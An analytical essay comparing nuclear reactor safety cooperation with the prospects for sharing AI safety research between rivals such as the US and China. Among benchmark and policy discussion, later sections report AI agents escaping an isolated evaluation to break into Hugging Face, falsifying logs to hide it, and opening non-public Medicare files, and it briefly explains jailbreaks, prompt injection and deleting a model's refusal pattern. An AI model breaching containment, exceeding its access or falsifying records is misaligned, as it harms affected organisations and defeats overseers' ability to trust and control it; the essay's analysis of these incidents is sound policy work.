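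Later events in China suggest that politics can override existing contacts. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear science, power, safety and security grew out of the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Ding's argument explains fairly well how a complex technology can cross a border once governments allow it, but is less useful for predicting when they will.

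### Physics, law and the choice of subject

According to Goldschmidt, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed in 1945 to keep their wartime nuclear technology secret, including what they knew about reactors. Most of that secrecy ended with a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. Enrichment stayed secret, but European countries pooled plutonium extraction at Eurochemic without political difficulty. By 1978, Goldschmidt described plutonium extraction as one of the most sensitive technologies of all. The chemistry had not changed since Eurochemic was founded, but governments had become more afraid of who might use it. India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium it had separated from reactor fuel.

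States could share research on pipe breaks and molten cores with little military risk because of the physics involved, but controlling fuel technology depended on law. American nuclear cooperation agreements, for example, require safeguards and physical protection and forbid partners to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without consent, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*. These terms let a country buy a reactor and share its accident data without receiving the means to make fissile material.

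Secrecy is a weaker barrier. When GE Hitachi wanted to enrich uranium with lasers in the United States, critics asked whether it could protect the classified details for decades. They also asked whether a profitable plant would encourage other states to develop the method from scratch, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. A government can learn from a rival's success that a method is worth developing, even if the details stay secret. Reactor accident experiments pose little of that danger, because knowing that a foreign team has cooled molten core material does not bring anyone closer to a weapon.

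Physics did not separate safety research from commercial advantage as it did from military advantage. A measurement of when cladding cracks is useful to the regulator and the fuel company for the same reason. The members dealt with this partly by choosing other subjects. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had given its research centre such broad tasks that its members quarrelled over them. In the early 1970s they settled on work mainly of public interest, including reactor safety and waste. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that its own work similarly moved from large development projects to safety tests, and that national industrial programmes took over the development projects.

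That choice worked best for severe accidents, where no company expected the results to help it sell much. It worked less well for fuel, which regulators could not leave out even though it was profitable. For fuel research, the members relied on contracts to protect the recipes for alloys, but the evidence of how the alloys behaved still had commercial value. Some of the companies might not have supplied their alloys for testing without that value.

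## Can AI safety research be shared without sharing AI capability?

Rivals could probably share some AI safety research, such as ways of checking claims about AI systems and agreed procedures for handling dangers, without giving away much that improves a model. Training methods are harder to share because a safer model is often also a better product, as is safer fuel cladding.

A country or company that shares safety research can lose its advantage in three ways. First, the research may have a capability externality, meaning that it also makes AI systems more capable. Second, the partners may have to reveal secrets. To estimate whether an AI system could help someone attack a power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid is protected. Third, joint work gives a dishonest partner new opportunities, such as hiding a flaw in software that both sides will use.

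When safety research also makes AI more capable, the effect of sharing it depends on who gains. Suppose the leading developer's model solves 60% of a set of tasks and a rival's solves 50%. If a shared method adds five points to both, the gap stays at ten points, but both models become more capable. If the leader was already using the method in secret, only the rival gains, and the gap shrinks to five points. A government that mainly wants its developers to stay ahead would object only in the second case, while one that fears powerful AI in anyone's hands would object in both.

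### How a safety method made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not teach it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

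1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points more, the chance is 88%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

A person might choose answer A because answer B explains how to make a poison, or because A solves a maths problem that B gets wrong. The score combines both reasons in one number, so training makes the model both safer and more useful. In 2022 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. RLHF had made the small model much better at doing what people asked, without teaching it more facts.

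Developers can collect ratings of harmlessness separately from ratings of usefulness, and partners could share only the harmlessness ratings. But the same training procedure works with both kinds, so anyone who learned it could also apply it to ratings of usefulness.

### Which areas could rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites RLHF as an example of a capability externality. The paper considers rivals such as the United States and China, and covers four areas in which people have proposed or begun international cooperation. For each area, Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation would advance the most capable systems anywhere, help a rival more than the leader, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

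| Area | Effect on capability | Secrets at risk | Opportunity for harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Usually little | Chip designs and data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | Better suited |
| Shared protocols | Little, because they record what everyone knows | Few, if they avoid security details | Steering standards towards one country's interests | Better suited |
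| Shared infrastructure | Software and computing power can serve other research | Details of national computing facilities | Misuse or tampering | Harder |
| Evaluations | Some testing techniques also improve performance | Knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks | Access to the models under test | Harder |

The paper does not advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas. It also does not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a riskier area could still be the better choice. Its conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, and risks vary within each area. In evaluations, for instance, partners can test whether a model produces biased answers without discussing weapons.

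### What would leak, and to whom

Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The techniques for getting the highest score might help developers improve a model, though the score itself does not. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and some developers have since built into their products. Any developer could use such a trick. Questions that test for knowledge of biological weapons pose a different danger, because someone trying to build a model with that knowledge could use them to measure progress. Partners can avoid part of the problem by sharing the software that runs the tests but not the sensitive questions.

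Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, such as which internal patterns appear when it gives a false answer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) classes this work as useful for both safety and capability. In an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, one of the most successful training methods searched a model's internal signals for a pattern that separated true from false answers, then used it to decide which training examples to trust. Any developer that can inspect its own model could use this method to make it more capable. Interpretability can also help people who want to remove safeguards. If researchers find the internal pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests, a developer can strengthen it, but someone who has downloaded the model can delete it.

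Robustness research deals with attempts to trick a model, such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. If partners share a new attack before they can stop it, criminals may use it. Sharing a defence mainly helps rival companies. Few customers would let an AI system handle their email if any message could take control of it, so a developer with a good defence can sell its model for more kinds of work even though the model has gained no new abilities.

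Oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Research on these methods is especially likely to improve AI capabilities too, because a better way of judging a model's answers is also a better way of training it. Developers with the strongest models might gain the most, since those models' work is the hardest for people to judge. Systems that only monitor a model for misbehaviour seem easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would take less risk by jointly testing these systems than by jointly testing the models themselves.

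The main risk of verification would be leaking information to a rival's intelligence services. If two countries agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre learns little about how to build a better model, but may learn how the building is guarded. The countries can limit what inspectors see, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did by agreeing on the resolution of sensors used in surveillance flights. They can also publish the verification software and pay outsiders to find flaws, which makes it harder to keep a flaw hidden.

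Shared protocols might define an AI incident or specify when a developer should stop a training run. They reveal little because they mostly contain what the parties already know. One exception is a standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a developer adjusts during training. A thief who obtains the weights has the model, so a standard that described a company's defences in detail would help anyone planning to steal it.

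### "Safetywashing" and its correlations

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They examined benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
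2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

In the paper, any correlation below 0.4 counts as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

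| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
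| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these benchmarks and advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

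The subject of a benchmark was a poor guide to its correlation. Resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation, but an older robustness benchmark of questions chosen to fool earlier models had a correlation of 0.82. The scoring rule could matter even more. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. If a model is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, the simplest version of the score gives it an average error of

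0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at only 0.20.

These results are limited evidence about sharing because Ren and colleagues compared different models and did not test what happens when a developer applies a safety method to one of them. More capable models may do better on a safety benchmark even if research aimed at that benchmark adds nothing to capability. A low correlation between safety scores and capability also does not prove that sharing is harmless, since a better defence against jailbreaks may still help a rival sell its model. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

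### What later studies found

Later researchers confirmed that some safety benchmarks track capability, but their work also gives reasons to doubt individual correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models turned to dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Models' safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *PropensityBench* used these ratings as a measure of general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had used ratings from the same site as a measure of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Both uses make sense, which shows how hard it is to separate alignment from capability.

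*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest update. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. For example, a widely reported measure of bias ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, so they are not limited to older systems.

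Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal research still has commercial value, because a developer that learned how to make a model refuse only harmful requests would have a safer model and fewer annoyed customers.

Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if they had the same format, such as multiple-choice questions, than if they were supposed to measure the same thing. This could have inflated some of the 2024 correlations, since TruthfulQA and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, as were many of the capability benchmarks. It can't explain all of them, because the correlation was almost as high for MT-Bench, in which another AI model grades written answers.

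*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also shows how easily a single correlation can mislead. It examines R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe actions in the records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Across 20 models, R-Judge's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test. The correlation was only 0.16 for how often the models recognised harmless records, although it had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested. The usual score was also easy to cheat, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once, so their own figures are uncertain too.

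### AI agents as safety researchers

Two experiments in 2026 raise a further difficulty, because the researcher was itself an AI system. Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced the first in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Wen and colleagues gave nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's unreliable labels. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. The agents' score was

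(*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*),

where *student* is the strong model's accuracy after training, *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, and *ceiling* is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the score is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but when Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on one of Anthropic's commercial models, it made no clear difference.

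Weak-to-strong supervision is safety research because of its purpose. But in one task the agents were raising a model's accuracy at judging which chat answers people prefer, and the other two tasks involved judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A company with no interest in safety might have set the same tasks to build a better assistant.

The second experiment was closer to pure safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents trained small models to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. A monitor rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used the test questions. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method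 also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it.

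In another test, an agent used one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of a more capable one, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit did not measure other kinds of misbehaviour.

These results make safety research harder to separate from capability in one respect. The agents proposed a method, trained a model, checked its score and tried again. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks, the same procedure would search for ways to make a model better at programming. Anthropic has published the software that organises the agents' work, so rivals can use it, but they also need a good model to do the research.

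The experiments also suggest that keeping a safety method secret may not protect an advantage for long. If a rival's agents can find a comparable method within days, the scarce resource is a test good enough to guide their search. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in this work to shift from finding ideas to designing such tests. Sharing tests for deception could then spread much of the safety benefit without revealing training methods. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities is riskier, because agents could use them to make a model more dangerous.

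Automation may also speed up capability more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues this could happen because safety is harder to measure, and Chen and colleagues share the concern. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in their experiment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues add that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. A partner that received this research could become more confident in its system without making it safer.

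### Is understanding a model the same work as improving it?

People who think safety research can be separated from capability research can point out that it often addresses a different question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that capability researchers show what a system can do, whereas safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of cases, a safety researcher studies the other 0.1%, and finding those failures need not make the model better at the rest. Other safety research, such as developing methods to confirm how much computing power a company has used, does not change a model at all.

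They can also choose topics deliberately, as reactor researchers did with severe accidents. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. This would replace arguments about a project's purpose with a number, but present methods don't measure the correlation reliably enough. A project that relied on R-Judge could have passed or failed depending on the fund's scoring rule and how many models it had tested.

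Some people think that understanding a model and improving it are the same work. To correct a fault, a developer has to find its cause and change the model's behaviour, and making the model better at programming takes the same steps. RLHF shows that safety and capability work can overlap in this way on a large scale. The use of internal signals to choose training examples suggests that interpretability could do the same. On this view, a safety topic may look separable from capability only because nobody has yet found a commercial use for it.

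A safety method can also give its user more power without making the model more capable. A model that follows its operator's wishes more precisely also does so for an operator who wants to censor the news or commit a crime. *Position* (2026) warns about deliberate misuse of alignment methods but does not call for the research to stop. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls the size of this danger an empirical question and recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of the danger.

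The case that safety research can be shared without sharing capability is convincing for verification and most protocols, where partners can share what they need without learning how to train a better model. It is weak for RLHF and for oversight methods that produce training signals. For interpretability, the examples show that safety research can also advance capabilities, but not how often or by how much.

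A controlled experiment would help settle the question. Researchers could take several copies of the same model, apply a safety method to some, give the others the same amount of ordinary training, and compare them all on a wide range of capability tests that were not used to develop the method. If interpretability methods repeatedly made models safer with no extra gain in capability, that would support sharing them. Capability gains similar to those from methods designed to improve capability would be evidence against sharing. Repeating the experiment on weaker and stronger models would show whether the leader or the rival had more to gain.

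Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but rejected a method only if it made the model clearly worse. If they also set a limit on improvement, agents could search for methods that increase safety and leave measured capability roughly unchanged.

Even that experiment would miss slower leaks, in which a published finding about how models work gives someone an idea for a better model years later. To measure those, outsiders would need to know how often the teams that build more capable models use their colleagues' safety research. AI companies could check their own records, but they have a commercial reason not to publish the answer.

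## Which conditions of nuclear safety cooperation exist in AI?

AI rivals may keep even a harmless safety method to themselves if neither side gains much from cooperating. Reactor owners and governments cooperated partly because test facilities were expensive, the technology changed slowly, and they could be harmed by one another's accidents. Regulators could also make operators act on research findings, and engineers agreed on many of the quantities to measure. AI developers and governments share some of the losses from one another's accidents, but the other conditions are weak or missing in AI.

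### Who owns the facilities

LOFT was so expensive to run that its American owner needed foreign partners to keep it open. The AI equivalent would be a frontier model and the computing power to run it, which belong mainly to companies that sell access to the model. A place in an average joint project cost €36,000 a year, which would hardly matter to these companies.

Much AI safety research doesn't need a large facility. Anthropic's nine agents, for example, spent about $18,000 on their weak-to-strong experiment. Outsiders have more trouble getting access to an unreleased model and its training records, because the company has to agree. In return for access, governments would have to offer something other than a share of the cost, such as expertise on weapons or an assessment that customers trust more than the company's own.

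Governments could instead build a shared computing centre. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some proposals model an AI research centre on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A shared centre would help researchers who lack computing power, but it would not give them access to the companies' models.

Including China would also be hard. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules stop Chinese companies from renting high-end computing power in third countries and have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Using a shared centre would be much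 the same as renting, so a Chinese team would probably need an exemption. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips. Reactor researchers shared facilities because of high costs, but the United States and China are each paying for their own AI facilities.

### Seven-year projects and seven-week leads

An average joint project in reactor safety lasted four years, and outsiders could then wait another three for the data. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of general capability. The frontier models that have led this index stayed in front for a median of about seven weeks. Seven years is about 365 weeks, so if every lead lasted that long,

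365 / 7 ≈ 52

models would take the lead between the start of such a project and the release of its data. The real number would probably be lower, since a few leads last much longer than the median. But even a six-month study would probably end with a different model in front.

Fuel researchers can expect the cladding they test today to still be in reactors when their results come out, but AI researchers who find a weakness in today's leading model can't expect customers to be using that model in seven years. Findings about methods may last longer. For example, Desai and colleagues' results on benchmarks held across older and newer models.

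The non-disclosure period is harder to adapt. Reactor fuel companies could accept a delay of several years because the data would still be useful afterwards. In AI, a three-year delay could leave outsiders with results about models that nobody uses any more, which is close to never publishing them.

Rapid change is also a reason to begin safety research early. Hatz describes an argument by Toby Ord, who studied the secrecy of the American bomb programme. Soviet spies got past even that programme's security, so Ord expects important AI ideas to leak too. A developer that delayed safety work until it was close to building a very powerful system would have little time to do it before rivals caught up.

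### When one company's accident harms another

Chernobyl led voters and governments to close reactors in countries that had nothing to do with the accident. An AI accident could hurt other developers in the same way, but a competitor may also pick up customers from the company responsible. Suppose the accident costs each competitor *L* in tighter rules and lost public trust, and brings it *G* in profit from new customers. Its net loss is

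*L* − *G*.

If an accident at one AI company leads to new rules that cost a competitor $1 billion, but also brings that competitor $1.5 billion from new customers, the competitor is $500 million better off and has no financial reason to help prevent the next accident. Reactor operators seldom gained customers from another operator's accident. An electricity company in Italy, for example, could not win Chernobyl's customers.

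In September 2026 the Trump administration and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at a December meeting on how to carry it out. The companies are to announce controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". These controls address the kind of break-in that happened that summer and apply to OpenAI's competitors too, but this doesn't prove that the break-ins led to the accord.

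So far these shared losses are small compared with a national decision to close every reactor, but larger ones are possible. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for all companies to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump opposes such restrictions.

Prominent Chinese experts seem less worried about sharing the losses. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution in AI development. Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong opposed slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else and that restrictions should target systems that might exceed their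 design limits or change their own goals. The specialists still supported working with the United States on safety risks.

If an American company's AI agent entered Chinese infrastructure by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack, a danger that reactor accidents rarely posed. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way. Both countries would lose from such a mistake, which gives them a reason to talk even if their companies gain from each other's failures.

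### Can regulators compel the companies?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a badly run power station, as it did at Peach Bottom, but no American agency has comparable authority over a frontier model. Under the White House accord, companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board review that company's compliance by the same January date. The accord is voluntary, so the White House cannot legally force a company to meet these dates.

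Other authorities have stronger powers. The European Union's AI Act allows fines, and China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an immediate risk of death or serious injury. But most companies with the strongest models are American, and the US federal government prefers voluntary commitments.

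This weakens international cooperation too. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the US and Chinese governments would each first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn another government about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it.

### Joint tests without a measured answer

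Reactor engineers could compare their results with limits on quantities such as the temperature of fuel cladding. AI developers have no equivalent limits, and many of their safety benchmarks mainly track capability. The contrast is only partial, because nuclear regulators also lack an agreed score for safety culture.

The closest AI practice to an international standard problem is joint testing by a network of government AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested an openly available model from Meta. In the next, early in 2025, teams from countries including Japan, Kenya and France tested two openly available models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They found that the models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI systems they used to grade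 the answers were also more reliable in some languages than in others, so people had to check the grading.

A later exercise covered AI agents that might leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyber attacks. The organisers focused on problems with the testing itself and did not try to rank the models.

Anyone with enough computing power can download an openly released AI model and repeat another team's test on it. The teams that simulated LOFT lacked this advantage, because nobody could rebuild the reactor to check its measurements. But the leading commercial AI models usually run on their developers' computers, and a developer can change a model between one institute's test and the next.

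Comparing results is harder. When institutes test whether an answer is harmful, they have to rely on human judgement because they have no measurement to compare it with, and reviewers may disagree. Whether an agent opens a protected file is easier to score, but if it fails, a more skilful tester might have got it to succeed. This is similar to the user effect in reactor simulations, except that there is no experiment to show which team was closest.

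### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. These pledges go further than a WANO peer review in one respect, because an embedded evaluator would stay beyond a short visit and could see how a company makes decisions while training a model and before releasing it.

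WANO's members let one another's engineers into their plants, but AI companies would probably not let a competitor watch a training run. Independent evaluators threaten trade secrets less, but they can't spread good practice as directly unless they are allowed to discuss one company's methods with another.

The pledges are too recent to judge by results. The White House accord requires auditors, but each company hires its own, and an auditor that wants to keep a client may be reluctant to report a serious fault. Similar pressure contributed to the false results at Halden.

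AI has a better record on outside investigation after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the breach. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

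The public could read these findings about six weeks after the breach, while WANO never publishes its reviews of individual plants. Knowing why the agents acted as they did also helps other developers more than knowing how many agents were involved, because other evaluations may give agents the same incentive. But METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand records, so a company could refuse such an investigation.

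Investigators also need records they can trust. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An evaluator who sees only the final log would miss this, so companies need to keep a separate record that agents can't change.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table compares this with nuclear reporting.

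| Rule or incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Power plants reporting to the American regulator | One, four or eight hours for urgent events, depending on their type |
| Early Notification Convention | Immediately, if a radioactive release may affect another country |
| Halden leak, 2016 | The regulator heard the next day |
| Incident Reporting System, short report | Within a month, but voluntary |
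| Medicare files, 2026 | 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, and 72 to 101 days after the agent opened them |

The ranges in the last row allow for any date in June and August. Even the shortest possible delay was much longer than the one at Halden.

The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI. Nobody had to evacuate after an agent opened the files, and a company may need time to work out what its agent did. OpenAI may have met the one-month target if the right comparison is the Incident Reporting System. But Australia was the affected party, and people whose records have been opened have a stronger claim to a quick warning than engineers at a plant with a similar valve.

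Faster reporting rules would have removed only part of the delay, because reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, and at least a month passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. Radiation monitors can detect a leak even if the operator says nothing, as Swedish monitors did after Chernobyl. With AI agents, the affected organisation may have to detect the incident. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

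Specialists also disagree about which incidents one government should report to another. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website could be enough to report. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the US and China to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare case would qualify under Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. The nuclear Incident Reporting System avoids part of this problem by also covering near misses.

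### What critics and advocates say about nuclear comparisons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has many uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a single class of military technology. AI systems are also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and specialists disagree about the risks. Critics also object that AI changes quickly and unpredictably.

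Some of these objections are weaker when AI is compared with reactor safety. Framatome, Westinghouse and other companies took part in joint projects, so private ownership does not rule out cooperation. The difficulty of detection matters a great deal for incident reporting, as the Medicare case shows, but much less for joint research on benchmarks. The speed of change is the most serious objection, because participants in most joint reactor projects assumed their results would still be useful years later.

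Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the IAEA as a model. They reply to critics that nuclear technology also has many uses, from medicine to farming, which the IAEA deals with, and that computing is also physical, since it needs chips, electricity and buildings that governments can control. They accept that nuclear governance began with failures and that AI can't wait as long for an international body as nuclear technology did. They most want to copy the IAEA's structure, which combines technical expertise with enough independence to contradict a powerful member. Its director general did this in 2003, when he told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

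That is a good argument for an independent technical body, but weaker evidence that rivals would pool research. IAEA inspectors check states that have accepted safeguards, whereas members of joint projects paid for experiments because they wanted the results, so a government could support one arrangement and refuse the other.

Hatz defends the comparison more modestly, arguing that nuclear history can supply useful concepts and encourage people to consider ambitious proposals even if the two technologies are quite different. It can also show what is unlikely to work. One study in her review used a model of technology races and found that investing in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Reactor operators faced a similar temptation when evidence of a larger safety margin allowed them to raise a plant's power.

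Another study concerns the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The study predicts that rivals will likewise reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests of their own set the pace of AI. He preferred to follow civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. This approach has much in common with reactor safety, so he was rejecting a slowdown rather than safety cooperation.

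### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round would be in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also expected a meeting by November, but called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

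The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer when the other side calls. Triolo thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. Trade officials lead the dialogue for now, whereas American and Russian nuclear laboratories made their fastest progress when scientists worked out the plans themselves.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would demand more than exchanging testing methods, because each government might then have to impose the requirements on its own companies.

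Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

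The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that it took place. The two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the AI dialogue could suffer if the truce ends, because it began as part of the trade talks.
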